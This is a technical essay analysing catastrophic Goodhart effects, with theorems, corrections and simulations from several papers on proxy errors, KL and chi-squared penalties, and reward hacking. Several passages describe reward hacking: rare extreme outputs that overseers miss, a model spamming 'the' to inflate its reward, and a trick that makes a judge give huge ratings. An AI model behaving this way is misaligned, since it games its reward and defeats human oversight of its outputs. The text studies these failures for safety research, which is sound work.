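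A less formal argument starts by grouping the proposals by how far the reviewer has misjudged them. Because the error is independent of true utility, every group has the same mix of proposals, with an average worth of 40. A threshold of 70 removes the worst proposals in each group, which can't bring the average of the rest below 40. Among proposals overrated by 20 points, it removes those worth less than 50. Among proposals overrated by 100 points, it removes only those worth less than −30, which is practically none of them, so the average stays at about 40.

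This also explains the zero-gain limit. When the error is heavy-tailed and the threshold is extremely high, nearly all the proposals that pass come from groups with errors so large that the threshold barely filters them. Independence is essential here because if the most overrated proposals were mostly bad, their group would have a low average before any filtering, and selecting from it could push true utility below the baseline.

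The proof solves the first of the two exercises in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. It works at every threshold, not only in the limit, and needs no assumption about the tails. The reviewer can be biased, as long as the bias is the same for good and bad proposals. The proof also covers selection without a fixed threshold, as long as a higher score never reduces an outcome's chance of selection. Drawing N outcomes and keeping the one with the highest score meets this condition.

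For errors with a smooth power-law tail, the same formula shows how fast the gain disappears. If P(X ≥ x) is proportional to x^(−k) and V is bounded, then for large t the weights are nearly proportional to 1 + kv/t, and the gain is approximately

k · Var(V) / t.

In the example, k is 2 and the variance of V is 1, so the gain is about 2/t, which agrees with the exact values of 0.20 and 0.02. The gain approaches zero but stays positive at every finite threshold.

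### Falling from the peak and falling below the baseline

With the power-law error, raising the threshold from 2 to 100 reduces average true utility from its peak of 0.80 to 0.02. Someone who had been using the threshold of 2 would have good reason to regret the change, but the result is still slightly better than the baseline of 0 that a random pick would give.

The gain peaks at a threshold of 2 because the minimum error is 1. Below 2, every good outcome passes, so raising the threshold removes only bad ones. Above 2, raising it also removes good outcomes, eventually at almost the same rate as bad ones.

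El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results that correspond to two of the columns in the table, for a true utility that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 concerns exponential errors. Once the threshold reaches 1, the expected true utility is constant at

e^λ / (e^λ − 1) − 1/λ.

Without selection, V averages 0.5. As selection tightens, the average among the outcomes that pass levels off at 0.90 if the error averages a tenth of the range of V (λ = 10), and at 0.58 if it averages the whole range (λ = 1). The correlation between score and true utility among these outcomes is exactly zero, because an exponential error exceeds the level needed to pass by 1/λ on average, whatever that level is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, since further optimisation neither helps nor harms.

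Their Theorem 3 shows that with power-law errors, the negative correlation between score and true utility approaches zero at very high thresholds. The earlier example, where the average fell from 0.88 back towards 0.5 as the threshold rose, had errors of this kind.

The "strong" decline is therefore a fall from the peak gain. In that example, k is 2.5 and the variance of V is 1/12, so the gain at high thresholds is about 0.21/t, which shrinks toward zero as t rises but never becomes negative.

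The theory also helps with a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang could only study numerically, in which V is again uniform but the error is lognormal. Their computations suggested that expected true utility rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, expected true utility must eventually return to 0.5, because a lognormal error is subexponential and V is bounded.

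### A simulation of the rise and fall

Kwa and colleagues tested the pattern by simulation, drawing N outcomes at random and keeping the one with the highest proxy value. They increased N from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials for each setting. True utility followed either a normal distribution or a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail. They scaled the variables so that true utility had twice the standard deviation of the error, except in one case where the error's variance was infinite. This scaling made the proxy fairly accurate in the bulk of the distribution.

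With normal errors, the true utility of the selected outcome rose steadily with N. Three other errors had moderately heavy tails: a lognormal and two t-distributions, with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. Each was paired with both distributions for true utility. In all six pairs, true utility first rose and then declined, although in one pair the decline came much later than in the others. With a Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that even its mean is infinite, selection never raised true utility noticeably above the baseline.

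Kwa and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their theorems, but that needs a qualification for one of the six pairs, which combines a lognormal error with a t-distributed true utility. A lognormal tail eventually becomes lighter than any power-law tail, including the t-distribution's, so true utility ultimately has the heavier tail and the pair fails Theorem 5's condition on the tails. The decline in the simulation is real, but it would not continue to the baseline. At some much larger N, the true utility of the selected outcome would start to rise again, this time without limit.

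### Costs that the floor leaves out

The guarantee that the gain is never negative covers only the true utility of the selected outcome, not the utility lost in searching for it. In the example with the power-law error, it takes about 2 draws on average to find an outcome that passes a threshold of 2, about 97 for a threshold of 10, and about 10,000 for a threshold of 100. If each draw reduces utility by 0.001, the gain after subtracting this loss is about 0.80 at a threshold of 2, 0.10 at 10, and −9.98 at 100. Strict selection can therefore leave the foundation much worse off than a random pick would have, without contradicting the theorem, if V doesn't already include the utility lost in reviewing proposals.

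The guarantee also does not cover the benefit that the optimiser loses by going past the peak. How much this loss matters depends on the purpose of the optimisation. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models using an AI to produce alignment research as drawing random strings of 10,000 bits and keeping those that human evaluators rate highly. Almost all such strings are gibberish. If the evaluators' errors were independent and heavy-tailed, and the true quality of the strings had a sufficiently lighter tail, then extreme selection would produce text that was no better on average than a random string. Apart from the resources spent on the search, nobody would be worse off than before, but they would have missed the useful research that a more moderate threshold might have found.

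## How a policy can score very high while hardly changing its behaviour

Conditioning on a high proxy value discards nearly everything the base model would have produced. A policy trained under a KL penalty can instead behave like the base model almost all the time and raise its average reward enormously by producing, on rare occasions, an outcome with an extreme proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed, such policies exist for any average reward, however high, and any positive limit on the divergence, however small.

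### Building the policy

Suppose the proxy reward of a base model's outputs follows the power law P(U ≥ x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1. The average reward is 2, and one output in 100 million has a reward of 10,000 or more. The new policy is defined by a threshold t and a number c smaller than t. It gives the outputs with rewards above t a total probability of c/t, and scales down the others to fill the remaining 1 − c/t. Within each group, the outputs keep their relative probabilities.

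With c = 10 and t = 10,000, the extreme outputs go from a probability of 0.00000001 to 0.001. Their average reward is 20,000, so they now contribute 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 to the mean, which rises from 2 to about 22. The KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99999999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats.

The extreme outputs have become 100,000 times more likely, but their contribution to the divergence is small because it is the logarithm of that ratio, 11.5, multiplied by their new probability, 0.001. Conditioning on the same threshold would give a divergence of 18.4 nats.

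Raising the threshold makes the divergence even smaller. If c also grows, but more slowly than t, the average reward rises without limit while the divergence shrinks.

| t | c | New probability of rewards above t | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.00001 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.13 |
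| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 20,000 | 0.0027 |

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues extends this to every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Rewards above t average more than t, so giving them a probability of c/t raises the mean by at least about c. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)).

If U is heavy-tailed, then for any a > 0, P(U > t) exceeds e^(−at) at arbitrarily large t. At those values of t, the divergence is less than about ac, so it can be made as small as we want by choosing a small enough a.

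A policy cannot score very high while hardly changing its behaviour if the proxy is light-tailed. If U is exponential with mean 1, then ln(1/P(U > t)) equals t, which cancels the t in the denominator. With c = 10 and t = 10,000, the mean rises by 10 and the divergence is about 10 nats. With a standard normal proxy, the divergence would be about 50,000 nats. Theorem 2 shows more generally that if a variable is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits how far its mean can rise, and the possible rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

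Theorem 3 applies the construction to language models. A model writes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can produce any reweighted distribution of finished texts by choosing each token with the probability that distribution assigns to it after the text so far. The total divergence over all the tokens then equals the divergence between the reweighted and original distributions of finished texts. So a language model could in principle follow the policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of an extreme text.

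### What happens to true utility

The construction so far does not involve V, so its effect on true utility depends entirely on what the extreme outputs are like. This applies, for example, to the earlier policy with c = 10 and t = 10,000.

If the outputs with extreme scores have the same average true utility as the rest, the policy's average true utility does not change when it produces them more often. The averages would match if a fault in the reward function occasionally gave a huge score to a text regardless of its quality.

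If the true utility V always lies between −1 and 1, any two outputs differ in V by at most 2. The policy has moved a probability of 0.001 to extreme outputs, so average V changes by at most 0.002, even if every extreme output is as bad as possible.

If V is −10,000 on the extreme outputs, which the policy produces once in 1,000 times, average true utility falls by about 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The rest of the time, the policy still writes the same kinds of text in the same proportions as the base model.

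Kwa and colleagues therefore describe the true utility V of such policies as "undetermined" in their introduction. In Corollary 1, they also assume that V is light-tailed, and conclude that as the divergence approaches zero, the average proxy reward can go to infinity while average true utility approaches a value "no higher than the base policy".

The reason is that a small divergence leaves little room to improve a light-tailed variable. For any s > 0, a standard inequality (due to Donsker and Varadhan) gives

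E_π[V] − E[V] ≤ (1/s) · (KL(π‖π₀) + ln E[e^(s(V − E[V]))]),

where E_π is the average under the new policy and E the average under the base policy. For a normal V with standard deviation σ, the best choice of s turns the right side into σ · √(2 · KL). With the foundation's standard deviation of 10 and a divergence of 0.0105 nats, no policy can raise average true utility by more than 1.45.

This inequality limits only a rise in V. Limiting a fall requires applying it to −V, which works only if E[e^(−sV)] is finite for some s > 0, meaning that the left tail of V must be light too. The definition of heavy tails covers only the right tail, so a "light-tailed" utility may still have a heavy left tail.

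For example, let V = −U whenever U is above 100, and V = 0 otherwise. This V never exceeds zero, so its right tail is as light as possible. But in the last three rows of the table, its mean falls by about 200, 2,000 and 20,000 while the divergence shrinks from 0.13 to 0.0027 nats. Corollary 1 allows the mean to fall without bound, because it requires only that the mean end up no higher than the baseline. Theorem 2 does not allow this, because it has the mean returning to its original value as the divergence goes to zero. Its proof covers only the highest mean possible at a given divergence, so it establishes only the upper limit. To rule out a fall, both tails of V must be light.

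If they are, average true utility returns to the baseline as the divergence goes to zero, however error and utility are related, so this version of the zero-gain limit does not assume independence. True utility stays near the baseline because the policy has hardly changed, whereas under conditioning it does so because extreme selection ends up selecting on error alone.

If V has a heavy right tail, a small divergence doesn't rule out a large gain in V either. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* asked what happens if both utility and error are heavy-tailed, and an author replied that "it could be anything": both could go to infinity, or one could while the other stayed finite.

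### Whether training would find such a policy

Theorem 3 is about which policies exist, so it doesn't show that training would arrive at one of them. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that with a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalised training objective has no maximum for any β. There is therefore no optimal policy to find, only many families of policies whose scores grow without limit.

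Some of these families improve true utility. Any policy that is better than the base model and has a finite divergence from it can be modified to produce an extreme output once in 1,000 times, with the threshold for "extreme" set high enough to reach the desired proxy reward. If V is bounded, its average stays close to the improved level. A policy can therefore get an enormous proxy reward with or without a real gain in true utility.

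Kwa and colleagues accept that low-divergence policies are just one of several families and that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence will both grow without limit, which might let true utility grow too. But they describe some settings in which they expect the gain in true utility to be about zero.

One objective applies a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to the average proxy reward before subtracting the divergence. Once the bounded function is close to its maximum, a policy can improve its score only by moving closer to the base model. Every near-optimal policy then diverges very little from the base model, and its true utility V is near the baseline if both tails of V are light. This argument is sound because it covers all near-optimal policies, not only the constructed ones.

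They also expect little or no gain when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it near a target. They base this on a toy model in which an AI can vary the quality of its responses, how often it "hacks" the reward (produces outputs with a huge error), and how severe the hacking is. If the divergence is fixed, the AI can hack more severely only by hacking less often or lowering quality. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, the AI can increase it much more by lowering quality than by hacking less often.

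With a power-law error, this comparison doesn't seem to hold. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the error X is independent of V with P(X ≥ x) = 1/x², and the cap is 0.5 nats. A policy uses 0.005 nats to raise average V by 0.1 and the other 0.495 to hack one response in 1,000. (This permits errors above 10¹⁰⁰, which makes the example unrealistic.) If the policy gave up its improvement in V and used those 0.005 nats to make the errors larger, it would multiply its expected reward from hacking by about 12. But it could get about the same increase by hacking 1% less often, with no loss of V. It could even use nearly the whole cap to raise V by almost 1 and still reach any proxy reward through rarer and more extreme errors. A cap on divergence therefore limits the gain in V but doesn't force it to zero.

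Their remaining argument is that successfully maximising this objective always leads to enormous proxy rewards, and that extreme optimisation of an imperfect proxy may force a trade-off between utility and error. That trade-off requires a dependence between utility and error, which Theorems 1 to 3 do not supply.

A reader of the online explanation objected that, in practice, a model could learn such a policy only if it came across some of the extreme outputs during training. In the worked example, the base model would need about 100 million attempts to produce one output with a reward above 10,000. Even then, the reward would be easy to spot as an outlier, because the average is 2.

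The author who replied called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in one claim. He still worried about future forms of reinforcement learning in which a model might reach extreme outcomes it had never sampled, or in which people could not observe the distribution of rewards. Someone who reads only the outputs would have trouble detecting the extreme texts, because a sample of 100 texts from the finished policy has a 90% chance of containing none.

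Training can find extreme outputs more easily when the error grows in small steps. Kwa and colleagues showed this with a language model of one billion parameters. They treated a learned reward model as the true utility and made a proxy by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times the word "the" appeared. During training, they adjusted the penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later its texts repeated the word a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Each additional "the" could raise the reward, so the model did not have to find an extreme text by chance. The experiment shows that training can exploit a heavy-tailed error, though this error was artificial.

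### Independent error with light tails

If the error is independent of V and the average of e^(U/β) is finite, the penalised objective does have an optimal policy, which weights each output by

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β).

Because of independence, the factor e^(X/β) has the same average at every level of true utility, so it cancels out of the distribution of V. What remains is the base distribution of V, reweighted by e^(V/β):

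E_π*[V] = E[V · e^(V/β)] / E[e^(V/β)].

Here π* is the optimal policy. The weight e^(V/β) increases with V, so the covariance argument for thresholds applies again, and the gain is never negative. If the foundation's true utility is normal with mean 40 and standard deviation 10, its average after optimisation is 40 + 100/β, which is 50 at β = 10 and 60 at β = 5. The size of the error doesn't affect these averages, but it does affect the divergence. If the error is also normal with standard deviation 10, the policy at β = 10 has a divergence of 1 nat, half of which comes from selecting larger errors.

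In Theorem 4, Kwa and colleagues go further and state that if X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution, then average true utility goes to infinity as β goes to zero. As written, the theorem needs two corrections.

The theorem's statement omits the assumption that X and V are independent, which Kwa and colleagues make elsewhere in the paper. The result fails without it. For example, if V is normal and X = −2V, then U = X + V = −V. All the stated conditions hold, but the optimal policy drives the average of V to minus infinity.

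The condition on the tails is also too weak. Light tails guarantee that the average of e^(sU) is finite for small positive s, but taking β → 0 requires it to be finite for every s. Suppose V and X are independent exponential variables with mean 1. For β above 1, the optimal policy exists and the average of V is β/(β − 1), which is 2 at β = 2 and 11 at β = 1.1. For β at or below 1, the average of e^(U/β) is infinite and no optimal policy exists, so the limit in the theorem is undefined.

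In this example, average V still grows without limit as β falls towards 1. If the error is instead exponential with mean 10 and V is unchanged, the optimal policy exists only for β above 10. As β falls towards 10, the average error goes to infinity, while average true utility V rises only from 1 to 1.11, even though both variables are light-tailed and independent.

The published proof is circular, so it doesn't reveal these cases. It splits the outputs at the median value of U and derives that average V is at least half its average in the lower group plus half its overall average. It then assumes that the overall average is infinite in the limit, which is the claim being proved. The theorem holds if X and V are independent and the averages of e^(sV) and e^(sX) are finite for every s > 0, as they are for normal variables, because the proof of Theorem 6 then carries over. For any level a, reweighting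 multiplies the ratio of outputs worth less than a to outputs worth more than a + 1 by at most e^(−1/β). This factor goes to zero as β does, so average V eventually exceeds a.

### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

The rare-outcome policy works because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an output becomes. One remedy in the online explanation is to cap that ratio directly, much as quantilizers do. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from a top fraction of the base distribution. If no output may become more than 100 times as likely, the best policy for the power-law proxy picks from the top 1% of outputs. Its average reward is 20, the highest possible under this cap.

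Chi-squared divergence is a softer way to penalise large ratios. It averages the ratio under the new policy and subtracts 1:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E_π[π/π₀] − 1.

The policy with c = 10 and t = 10,000 makes extreme outputs 100,000 times more likely and produces them with probability 0.001, so its chi-squared divergence is about 100. Its KL divergence is 0.0105.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this penalty. They define reward hacking as a loss below the baseline: a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with lower true utility than the base policy. They assume that U and V have a positive correlation r under the base policy. With σ_U and σ_V as the standard deviations under that policy, their theorem is

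(E_π[V] − E[V])/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [(E_π[U] − E[U])/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²(π‖π₀))].

The proof measures U and V in standard deviations from their means and subtracts r times V from U. The remainder is the part of the proxy that true utility doesn't account for, and its variance under the base policy is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can change a variable's average by at most the variable's standard deviation times √χ². So this part can add at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) to the proxy, and any further rise in the proxy must come from true utility.

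The right side of the inequality is zero for the base policy, so its maximum is at least zero, and a policy that reaches this maximum can't have a negative gain. This requires only that U and V have finite variance, not independence or light tails.

The 1/x² power law has infinite variance, so the theorem does not cover it. With P(U ≥ x) = 1/x³, the variance is finite but the proxy is still heavy-tailed. The rare-outcome policy with c = 10 and t = 10,000 now raises the average proxy by 15, or about 17 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about a million. At a correlation of 0.9, the term in square brackets is 17 − 436, so the base policy would do much better on the penalised objective.

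The guarantee is quite restrictive, however. A developer needs to know r, which depends on the true utility that nobody can measure directly. The theorem also excludes any policy that produces an output the base model never would, even a better one. Finally, the guaranteed gain is positive only if the proxy rises by more than √(1 − r²) times the greatest possible rise, which is √χ² standard deviations. At r = 0.5, the proxy must achieve more than about 87% of that maximum.

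Sometimes the penalty blocks an obvious improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct an example for every r between 0 and 1. In their example for r = 0.5, the base model gives a good reply (V = 1, U = 1) half the time and a bad reply (V = −1, U = 0) half the time on two-thirds of prompts. On the remaining third it has only one reply (V = 0, U = −1). A policy that always gave the good reply where it could would raise average V from 0 to 0.67 and average U from 0 to 0.33. But the penalty for any step in that direction is larger than the rise in the proxy, so the best policy under the penalty is the base policy. Here the penalty that guarantees against a loss also prevents any gain.

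Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the penalty in five simulated settings, including traffic control, insulin dosing and a form of RLHF in which a larger reward model stood in for true utility. Without a penalty, the optimised policy did worse than the base policy in all five. In RLHF, the base policy scored 16.37 and the policy optimised without a penalty scored 9.16. The optimised policy scored 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, each at its best strength. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between training runs. A developer without access to true utility also could not be sure of choosing the best strength.

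In tasks with many steps, what the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its individual actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalised changes in how often the policy reached each combination of situation and action. In insulin dosing, the base policy scored −72.6 (in thousands). Penalising changes in individual actions did not improve the score (−74.8 with chi-squared and −73.4 with KL), but penalising changes in how often the combinations occurred raised it to −47.6 and −48.9 respectively.

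## How a dependent error pushes true utility below its starting level

When the error is independent of true utility, selection never does worse than a random pick, because a better outcome is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. If the error depends on V, the weight of an outcome worth v becomes

w(v) = P(X ≥ t − v | V = v),

so v affects the weight in two ways. A better outcome still needs a smaller error, but it may also have a lower chance of getting an error of any given size. The formula for the gain, Cov(V, w(V)) / E[w(V)], still holds. The step that fails is the one that kept the covariance from being negative, because w(v) can now fall as v rises.

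### Two values of V with different tails

Let V be +1 or −1 with equal probability, as before, so that the baseline is 0. This time let P(X ≥ x) be 1/x³ when V is +1 and 1/x² when V is −1, for x ≥ 1. Large errors are then more common on bad outcomes. For any t ≥ 2,

E[V | U ≥ t] = [(t + 1)² − (t − 1)³] / [(t + 1)² + (t − 1)³].

| Threshold | Good outcomes that pass | Bad outcomes that pass | Average true utility of those that pass |
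|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 11% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3.7% | 4.0% | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.14% | 0.83% | −0.72 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0098% | −0.98 |

At a threshold of t = 2, the result is the same as with the independent error. Good outcomes need 2 units less error to pass, and at low thresholds this advantage outweighs any other effect. But the ratio of a bad outcome's chance of passing to a good outcome's is (t − 1)³/(t + 1)², which grows roughly in proportion to t. The average falls below the baseline at a threshold of about 3.9 and then tends to −1, the worst value V can take.

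A foundation would face this problem if its reviewer sometimes greatly overrated proposals of any kind, but overrated harmful ones by more. Funding proposals from the top half of the scores would work well, but funding only from the top 4% would be no better than picking at random. About 86% of the projects in the top 0.5% would be harmful.

The reviewer in this example is also biased, with errors that average 1.5 on good outcomes and 2 on bad ones. Subtracting these averages gives the error a mean of zero for both values of V, but the average true utility is still about −0.75 at a threshold of 10 and −0.98 at 100. This version solves the second exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which is to find an unbiased evaluator whose favourite plans are worse than random.

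Dependence can also raise true utility. If we swap the two tails, so that the good outcomes get the larger errors, average true utility is 0.89 at a threshold of 10 and tends to +1 as the threshold rises. Strict selection favours the values of V that most often come with very large errors.

### Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang: a loss without limit

Theorem 6 in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* states that E[V | U ≥ t] can tend to minus infinity even if, at every value of V, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance ε². The effect therefore doesn't require the errors on bad outcomes to have a much larger spread, as they do in the example, where their variance is infinite.

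In the proof, true utility is never positive, and −V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The baseline is therefore −1, and V has no lower bound. At each value v, the error takes a single negative value half the time. The other half of the time it follows a power law, so that for large x

P(X ≥ x | V = v) = ½ · (η/x)^(3 + 1/(1 − v)).

The negative value brings the mean to zero, and the scale η, which varies a little with v, sets the variance to ε². (The published formula makes the negative value twice as large as it should be, but the proof uses only the positive errors.)

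The exponent is 4 at v = 0, 3.5 at v = −1 and 3.1 at v = −9, and it approaches 3 as outcomes get worse. These small differences matter far out in the tail. With ε = 1, an error above 1,000 is more than 400 times as likely at v = −9 as at v = 0, although the error has the same mean and variance at both.

Very bad outcomes are rare to begin with, which works against this effect. Among the outcomes that pass a high threshold t, the frequency of V = −h is roughly proportional to

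e^(−h) · t^(−1/(1 + h)).

The first factor reflects how rare bad outcomes are in the base distribution. The second reflects the disadvantage better outcomes have because their tails are lighter, and it shrinks as h grows. The product is largest near h = √(ln t) − 1, so the typical outcome that passes gets worse without limit as t rises, though very slowly. For ε = 1, the averages are approximately as follows.

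| Threshold | Share that passes | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | −1 |
| 0 | 30% | −0.4 |
| 10 | 25 in a million | −1.1 |
| 100 | 12 in a billion | −1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 in 10²² | −3.5 |

As in the two-valued example, mild selection raises true utility, but strict selection pushes it below its starting level. The loss at the stricter thresholds in this table is modest, even though true utility tends to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

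A high correlation between proxy and true utility does not prevent this limit. Because the error has a mean of zero at every value of V, the correlation under the base distribution is 1/√(1 + ε²). With ε = 0.1, the correlation is 0.995, and the theorem still applies. Matching the mean and variance of the errors doesn't prevent the limit either, since neither determines how often extreme errors occur.

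### A model in which only near-worthless outcomes get huge errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi build a stronger dependence into their second model. True utility is exponential with mean 1, so the baseline is 1 and the worst possible value is 0. Writing k for the exponent of the error's tail, their error satisfies

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v · ((x/η)^k − 1)) for x > η.

This probability shrinks faster when v is higher. When true utility is very close to 0, it hardly shrinks at all, so almost worthless outcomes can get enormous scores. Averaging over V gives an ordinary Pareto distribution, P(X > x) = (η/x)^k.

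Among the outcomes whose error exceeds x, true utility is again exponential, but its mean is only (η/x)^k. At a high threshold, nearly everything that passes does so because of its error, which gives their result:

E[V | U > t] ≈ (η/t)^k.

True utility therefore goes to its minimum. With η = 1 and k = 2, its average rises from 1 to about 1.8 at a threshold of 4, then falls to 0.14 at 10 and 0.0001 at 100.

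Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise that true utility falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the results for independent errors. The difference comes from measuring optimisation by the threshold instead of by the share of outcomes it discards. A threshold of 100 passes one outcome in 10,000 if k is 2 and one in a million if k is 3. Average true utility is about equal to the share that passes, so it is about 0.0001 in the first case and 0.000001 in the second. For selections that keep the same small share, the exponent k makes no difference. The faster fall is therefore no reason to prefer a proxy with heavier-tailed errors.

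The model's Pareto distribution hides the fact that, for any fixed v above 0 and any k above 1, the error's tail is lighter than an exponential's. The heavy tail appears only when we combine all the values of V, so someone who studied the errors separately at each level of true utility would find light tails at every level except zero.

### Light tails do not prevent a loss

When the error is independent of true utility V and has a light enough tail, stricter selection raises an unbounded V without limit. This can fail when the error depends on V, even if the error has a mean of zero and a light tail at every value of V. A footnote by Kwa and colleagues gives a counterexample. Let V follow a standard normal distribution. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise the error is zero, so the proxy equals V.

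If every outcome had this error, average true utility would grow roughly as t/5. In the counterexample, errors don't raise the scores of very good outcomes, and a score of 10 is far more likely to come from an ordinary outcome with an error of about 9 than from an outcome worth 10. So almost all outcomes that pass come from the noisy range between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues state that average true utility tends to 0, the baseline.

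That limit appears to be wrong. Within the noisy range, an outcome worth 1 needs an error of t − 1 to pass, and an outcome worth 0 needs an error of t. If the error is normal, the first becomes overwhelmingly more likely than the second as t rises, so the outcomes that pass concentrate near the top of the range and the limit is 1. The limit would be 0 if the error within the range had a subexponential tail, because all values in the range would get equal weight.

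The footnote's point still holds. Removing the error from the best and worst outcomes makes the proxy more accurate but reduces an unlimited gain to at most 1 in the limit.

Moving the noise can turn this capped gain into a loss. If the proxy is exact except when V is between −2 and −1, where the error is again normal with mean 0 and variance 4, the limit is −1, the highest value in the noisy range. This happens even though the proxy is exact for 86% of outcomes, correlates at about 0.8 with true utility, and has unbiased, light-tailed errors.

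| Threshold | Average true utility, noise for V in [−1, 1] | Average true utility, noise for V in [−2, −1] |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 | −0.97 |
| 10 | 0.57 | −1.22 |
| 100 | 0.96 | −1.04 |

In the second column, the average falls as the threshold goes from 2 to 4 and then rises towards 1, so a simulation that stopped at 4 could easily suggest a return to zero. In the last column, the loss appears at low thresholds. About one outcome in 1,800 passes a threshold of 4, and a large foundation could apply a standard that strict.

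These cases limit the claim in Majka and El-Mhamdi's abstract that dependence "does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect" if true utility and error are both light-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for the case in which V and X are jointly normal and V has the larger variance. Average true utility then keeps rising in proportion to the threshold, and it rises faster if the covariance between V and X is negative. Suppose the true utility of the foundation's proposals has a standard deviation of 10 and the error has one of 5. Each extra point on a high threshold adds 0.8 points of true utility if the error is independent, and about 1.08 points if the covariance is −30. A reviewer with that negative covariance tends to underrate good proposals and overrate bad ones, so a proposal that scores very high is probably even better than its score suggests.

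Joint normality is a very restrictive form of dependence, because the relation between V and X is the same straight line at every level. Strict selection keeps helping if the proxy is positively correlated with true utility, and does unlimited harm if the correlation is negative, but in that case the proxy was misleading from the start. Goodhart's law is mainly of interest when a proxy looks good at first and fails later. This requires the relation between V and X to change at some level, as it does at the edges of the noisy ranges in the table.

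The covariance argument also suggests a weaker assumption than independence that still prevents a loss at threshold t. The assumption is that P(U ≥ t | V = v) never falls as v rises, so a better outcome is never less likely to reach the threshold than a worse one. The error may still be biased, heavy-tailed or larger for some values of V than for others, as long as this condition holds. It holds for jointly normal U and V with positive covariance, and it fails in every example above where selection ends in a loss.

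### The dispute over independence

Kwa and colleagues say they would like to weaken the independence assumption, while critics of the original forum post thought the assumption missed the main problem. One critic argued that people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. An expert may judge ordinary proposals for AI alignment research reliably, but a proposal containing superhumanly clever manipulation would mislead the expert systematically. The critic did not expect the resulting errors to behave like independent noise. If systems with bad aims are the most likely to write manipulative proposals, the largest errors will fall on bad outcomes, as in the two-valued example.

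Another reader pointed out that we compute the error X from U and V, so we should expect it to depend on V unless we have a reason to think otherwise. The premise is right, but this kind of dependence is not always harmful. Suppose the proxy U is independent of true utility V. Then X = U − V depends strongly on V, since worse outcomes have larger errors on average. Yet every outcome is equally likely to pass any threshold, so selection leaves average true utility at the baseline.

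The same distinction affects a suggestion that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call speculative. If true utility has a heavy lower tail and the measure has no heavy tail, the upper tail of the error mirrors the lower tail of true utility. They infer that the harm from over-optimisation might depend mostly on which tail of true utility is heavier. But a large error on a harmful proposal does harm only if the proposal also scores high enough to be selected. Suppose the foundation's reviewer scores proposals from 0 to 100 and gives 50 to one that would do 10,000 points of damage. The error is 10,050, but the proposal still fails any threshold above 50.

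A simulation in the same paper shows how that can happen. A recommendation algorithm has a single setting, which controls how far it moves its suggestions after each answer from a user. Recommendations gradually shift the user's tastes, but the measure gives the user's original taste ten times its real weight, so it underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 random settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored about 56,500 on the true goal, while the setting that the measure ranked first scored 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't give the average over all settings, so it's unclear whether 986 is below the baseline. The error has no random component. It comes from one wrong assumption about the user and is very large at the setting that the measure ranks first.

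The forum post's authors replied that independence is a strong but reasonable assumption for a toy model. Some features that raise a plan's rating also make the plan better, such as a solution to a real technical problem, while others, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone, do not. One author thought that the features behind extremely large errors, such as a trick that gets the judge to type a huge number into the rating box, would probably have little effect on V in either direction. This is plausible if the trick works equally well in any plan. It is less plausible if a system uses the trick to get the judge to approve something harmful, because the trick then appears mainly in harmful plans that need it to win approval.

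They also said they hadn't studied cases in which utility goes to minus infinity because that would require an assumption about how error and utility depend on each other, and they could not think of a simple one. They still considered extremal Goodhart effects more important overall.

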